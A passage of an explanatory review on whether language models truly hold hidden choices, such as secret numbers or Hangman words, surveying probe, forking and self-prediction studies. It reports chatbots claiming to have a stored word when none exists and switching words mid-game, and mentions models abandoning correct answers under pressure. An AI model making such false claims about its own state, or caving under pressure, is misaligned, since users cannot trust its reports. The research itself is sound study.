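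With 200 trials per number, 1.085 is only about 1.5 standard errors above 1, so that result alone is compatible with a stored number. But if the model had stored a number, the sum should be 1 for any range, and for the same version of GPT-4o it was 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20.

Even a sum of 1 for every range wouldn't prove that the model had stored a number. Suppose we ask Nora in separate conversations whether she had both a brother and an accordion, just a brother, or just an accordion. Here are four ways she might produce her answers:

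| How Nora answers | "Both?" | "Just a brother?" | "Just an accordion?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a random choice at the start | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Makes a new random draw for each question | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Always answers as if B were true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Says no to every guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can't tell from the rates whether Nora has stored a choice or makes a new draw for each question. To find out, we have to ask all three questions from the same point in one conversation, returning to that point before each one. If Nora has stored a choice, she says yes to exactly one of them. With new draws, that happens only about 45% of the time.

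A sum of 0 is also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models answer no to each guess because any single guess is probably wrong. A model that does this might still name 7 every time someone asks for its number.

### Identical transcripts

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues more directly against a stored choice. The internal state of a standard language model depends only on its fixed parameters and the tokens it has processed. If ten conversations contain the same request to choose a number secretly and the same reply, "DONE", the model is in the same state in all ten. If it later names 3 in one conversation and 7 in another, the difference must have arisen after "DONE", so neither conversation had its own secret number before then.

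Shkolnikov tested this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, using a list of ten options. When the context contained only the instruction to choose, the models' later answers were spread across all ten. When the context stated which option was the secret, the models assigned it about 99.9% probability. So these models can answer consistently with a secret choice, but only if the choice is written in the context.

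The argument allows that a model may have the same favourite answer in every conversation. If a model would always name 7, we could say 7 was settled all along, although the model didn't choose it during the game.

For Nora, this means that the model's state before a reply is the same, apart from rounding differences, whether or not she goes on to mention an accordion.

Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, describes a similar example from a classroom game. A player asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether its secret object was relatively small, then resampled the answer 16 times from the same history. The model answered yes 14 times and no twice. The original game, in which the model had answered yes, ended with a lamp as the secret object. A new game that continued from one of the no answers ended with a car.

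### Secrets that seem to drift

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a similar game with ten candidates. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which candidate the model had selected. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and on 23% when they were named things. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model's internal goal drifts.

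Shkolnikov objects that the model may not have made an earlier choice that could drift. Each turn adds text to the context, which can change the answer the model is most likely to give when asked. In Shkolnikov's version of the experiment, the answers changed in a similar way when no secret was written down, and almost never changed when one was. Shkolnikov's explanation seems better because it accounts for the changes without assuming an earlier choice that nobody observed.

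Luo and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to stay close to its first answer, which reduced the changes from 37% of turns to 14%. Such training can make a model's answers steadier without giving the model anywhere to store a choice.

Huang and colleagues looked for contradictions in longer games. The model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. They used 60 objects and counted a contradiction when none of them fitted all the answers so far. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and answered all 250 consistently in 13.5% of games.

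They take this as evidence that the model had no object in mind, but one of their control tests weakens the case. When they told the model at every step which object it was supposed to have chosen, it contradicted itself even sooner on average, after about 68 questions, although it finished more games (21%). A player can evidently know the object and still make mistakes about its weight or density, so contradictions alone don't show that the model had no object in mind.

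A third test asked models to think of four numbers and then shuffle and remove them over several turns. If a player follows the steps correctly, the last remaining number always equals one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave two matching numbers in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before it replies, did so in all 150 trials. But it could have picked the four numbers only when the final question arrived and worked through all the steps then.

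### Forked games of Hangman

In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows a blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had models host this game. After four turns, they split the conversation into several copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates were the revealed word and four others, all supposed to fit the letters so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four and hadn't given the word away earlier.

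Each percentage below comes from 50 games:

| What the model could use | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| A short private note, rewritten after each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Four existing memory systems scored between 0% and 14%. These systems save information from the visible conversation, so they recorded the player's guesses but not the host's word.

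In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, and a medical student asked about symptoms. The private note raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3 32B never scored above 20% with any kind of memory. Without private memory, Qwen3 32B often named the illness during the game.

### What the impossibility proof rules out

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no system can host such a game properly without private memory. They call a system *public-only* if the probabilities of its next reply depend only on the visible conversation. Their theorem is that a public-only system can't guarantee both of these conditions:

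- *Hidden-state consistency*: for some fixed secret, every reply is the one the rules require for that secret.
- *Public underdetermination*: until the rules of the game single out the secret, at least one other secret also fits the conversation.

Applied to Hangman, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle".
2. The player guesses N. The host should accept it if the word is "planet" and reject it if the word is "puzzle".
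3. A public-only system has the same conversation in both cases, so its probabilities for the next reply are the same in both.
4. No single reply can be right for both words, so the system can't be consistent.

But a host that always plays with the word "planet" meets both conditions without any memory, because it can work out every reply from the guess and its one fixed word. It meets the first condition because all its replies are correct for "planet", and the second because other six-letter words still fit the early part of the game.

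The proof goes wrong at step 4. The first condition requires correct replies for *some* fixed secret, but the proof requires them for *every* secret that still fits. The host that always uses "planet" would give the wrong reply if its word were "puzzle", but it never uses that word.

The argument does hold for a host that chooses freely. Suppose Nora secretly picks A, B or C at random, with her usual weights, and the conversation looks the same whichever she picks. A user then asks about the accordion. If she has no memory of her pick, she must say yes with the same probability *q* whichever it was. Yes is correct for A and C, and no is correct for B, so the chance that her answer matches her pick is 0.64*q* + 0.36(1 − *q*). This is highest, at 0.64, if she always says yes. If she says yes 64% of the time, her answer matches only 54% of the time.

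So the proof rules out a free choice that lasts without private memory and leaves no trace in the visible text, but not a secret that training has fixed in the model's parameters. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes, for example, a model trained to hint at the word "gold" without revealing it. A host could even calculate a different word for each player from the player's first message. Neither kind of secret requires a choice during the game, and both are dispositions in the sense discussed earlier.

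The forked test has the same limitation, because a host that always used "planet" would score 100%. This is plausible, since GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word. To detect a free choice, we need to see the same word each time we regenerate the reveal within one game, and different words across new games with the same visible text.

### Whether the reasoning survives

A model that chooses a secret word in its private reasoning can use that word on later turns only if the software keeps the reasoning in the context. Baldelli and colleagues report that standard chat interfaces discarded this reasoning. They tried Hangman on three of these interfaces on 25 November 2025: ChatGPT (with GPT-5.1), Gemini 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

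Gemini displayed a summary of its reasoning, which showed that it chose "GALAXY" on the first turn. When the player asked about the letter A, the new reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini told the player there was no A.

All three chatbots later said that they had no stored word. This is weak evidence, because the question included an instruction to say so if they couldn't see the word in the conversation.

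Newer models have replaced all three, and a developer can start or stop keeping the reasoning without changing the model, so these results don't show what current products do. The check with regenerated reveals and new games works for any product that lets users regenerate replies.

### Reading an answer before it appears

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a *probe*, which is a simple formula, to predict something from these numbers, such as the answer the model will give.

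Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five small models that had to reason in writing before answering a yes-or-no question. The probes used the activations from just before the reasoning began. On three of the four tasks, with one exception, the probes scored a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case more than 90% of the time. They did worse, at 69–88%, on logic puzzles, the task where written reasoning helped the models most.

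Cox and colleagues then shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found. This often reversed the answer, more often than equally large shifts in unrelated directions did. In one case, the altered model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. So on some tasks, a model may have largely settled its answer before it writes the reasoning that seems to lead to it.

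*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar split for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, probes could predict the model's answer better than chance while it was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the answer became readable much more gradually.

These probes predict how answers vary across questions, whereas Nora gives different replies to the same question. The activations before her first word are the same in every sample, so no probe reading them could predict her reply better than by guessing B every time. A very good probe might recover the weights 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34, but we already have those from sampling.

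Experiments on rhyme suggest that a network can prepare for several answers at once. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and planned for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of planned rhymes in 23 open models. If something similar happens with Nora, the network may prepare for both a brother and an accordion before the first random draw, without choosing between them.

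Once Nora starts to reply, each sample has its own text, and an answer can become settled before she states it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this without a probe. A small Qwen model answered simple arithmetic questions, writing several lines before a yes-or-no verdict. At each token, they calculated how much more probability the model gave one verdict than the other. The preference became stable an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, even when the verdict was wrong. They used greedy decoding, so we don't know how much random draws would change this. But if Nora begins, "Only one thing in there, and it wheezed," the accordion is probably settled before she names it.

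Probes can also make an answer look settled when it isn't. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested activations from just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate in its reasoning. In a small Qwen model, the candidate it was about to mention could be read from the activations 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, where chance was 19%. So a successful probe may have detected only the next word. In another model, with a different task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate.

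*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives a similar warning about arithmetic. A standard probe read an intermediate result correctly 64% of the time before the written working began, but a stricter test, with rules fixed in advance, found no evidence that the model had already calculated it.

### Asking the model what it would say

An easier method is to ask the model to predict its own answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a test by Binder and colleagues in which a model counts as introspecting if it predicts its own outputs better than an equally informed outside model can. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own outputs, and these models passed the test.

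Models seem to be worse at predicting their own answers when nothing favours one answer. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4, could predict their own outputs fairly well. But when two rules applied equally well to a situation, the models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would follow. This result is the closest to Nora's case, although these models are now old.

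Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They measured behaviours such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, then asked each model how often it would behave that way in different situations. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When the researchers asked instead about capable AI agents in general, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The larger models were no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

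*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding by Song and colleagues that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict that of other models.

Even if the model could predict its own answers perfectly, that wouldn't give Nora a stored answer. The most accurate prediction would be that she'll say she had an accordion 64% of the time. If the model simply predicted "She'll say she had an accordion," that prediction would be another sampled reply, this time to a question about what she'll say.

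### Whether the model believes its character

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes to compare what a character says with what the model represents as true. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then had two open models play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested the probes on claims the character would have believed but we now know are false, for example that light travels through an invisible aether.

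On this scale, 0 is the model's typical score for false statements and 1 is its typical score for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, although the model played the parts convincingly. Prompting alone also changed the model's representation of truth very little. A more thorough kind of character training raised the scores by 0.12. It also made the model defend the claims much more often when challenged, 62% of the time compared with 14%.

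So a model can role-play Darwin while still representing the claim that the aether exists as false. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may partly measure how plausible or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

The difference between the actor and the part is harder to apply to Nora's accordion. Darwin's mistakes conflict with real-world facts that the model learned in training, but there is no such fact about Nora's room. A truth probe might still give "Nora had an accordion" a high score in her context. But before she answers, that score would be the same in every conversation, so it could show that the model leans towards an accordion, but not that this particular Nora already has one.

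### A secret word and an eye colour

A hidden note reading "accordion, no brother" would work like the "teapot" note in twenty questions. It would settle C in Nora's conversation for as long as the software keeps the note, even if she never mentions her room.

What the note establishes about Nora depends on its wording, though. "She had an accordion" describes her past, while "Say accordion, it's funnier" settles what she will say but not whether she is joking.

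Nora's eye colour differs from a secret word in Hangman because nobody has to choose it. A Hangman host has to choose a word, so if a chatbot says it has thought of one and no word is stored anywhere, its claim is false and there is no secret word for the player to find. But when Nora says her eyes are green, she isn't claiming to have made an earlier choice, so the failures at Hangman don't show that she was wrong about her eyes.

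The two cases are closer if the game is part of the story. Suppose Nora tells a user that she once beat her captain at Hangman with a word he never guessed. In her story, it is true that she had a word, but which word it was is an open trait, like her eye colour. Nobody outside the story is trying to guess it.

A user who plays Hangman against Nora is playing a real game, so they need the word to stay the same whatever letters they guess, and can fairly complain if it changes. But it's fine for her eye colour to be undecided until she mentions it, as long as she keeps to it afterwards.
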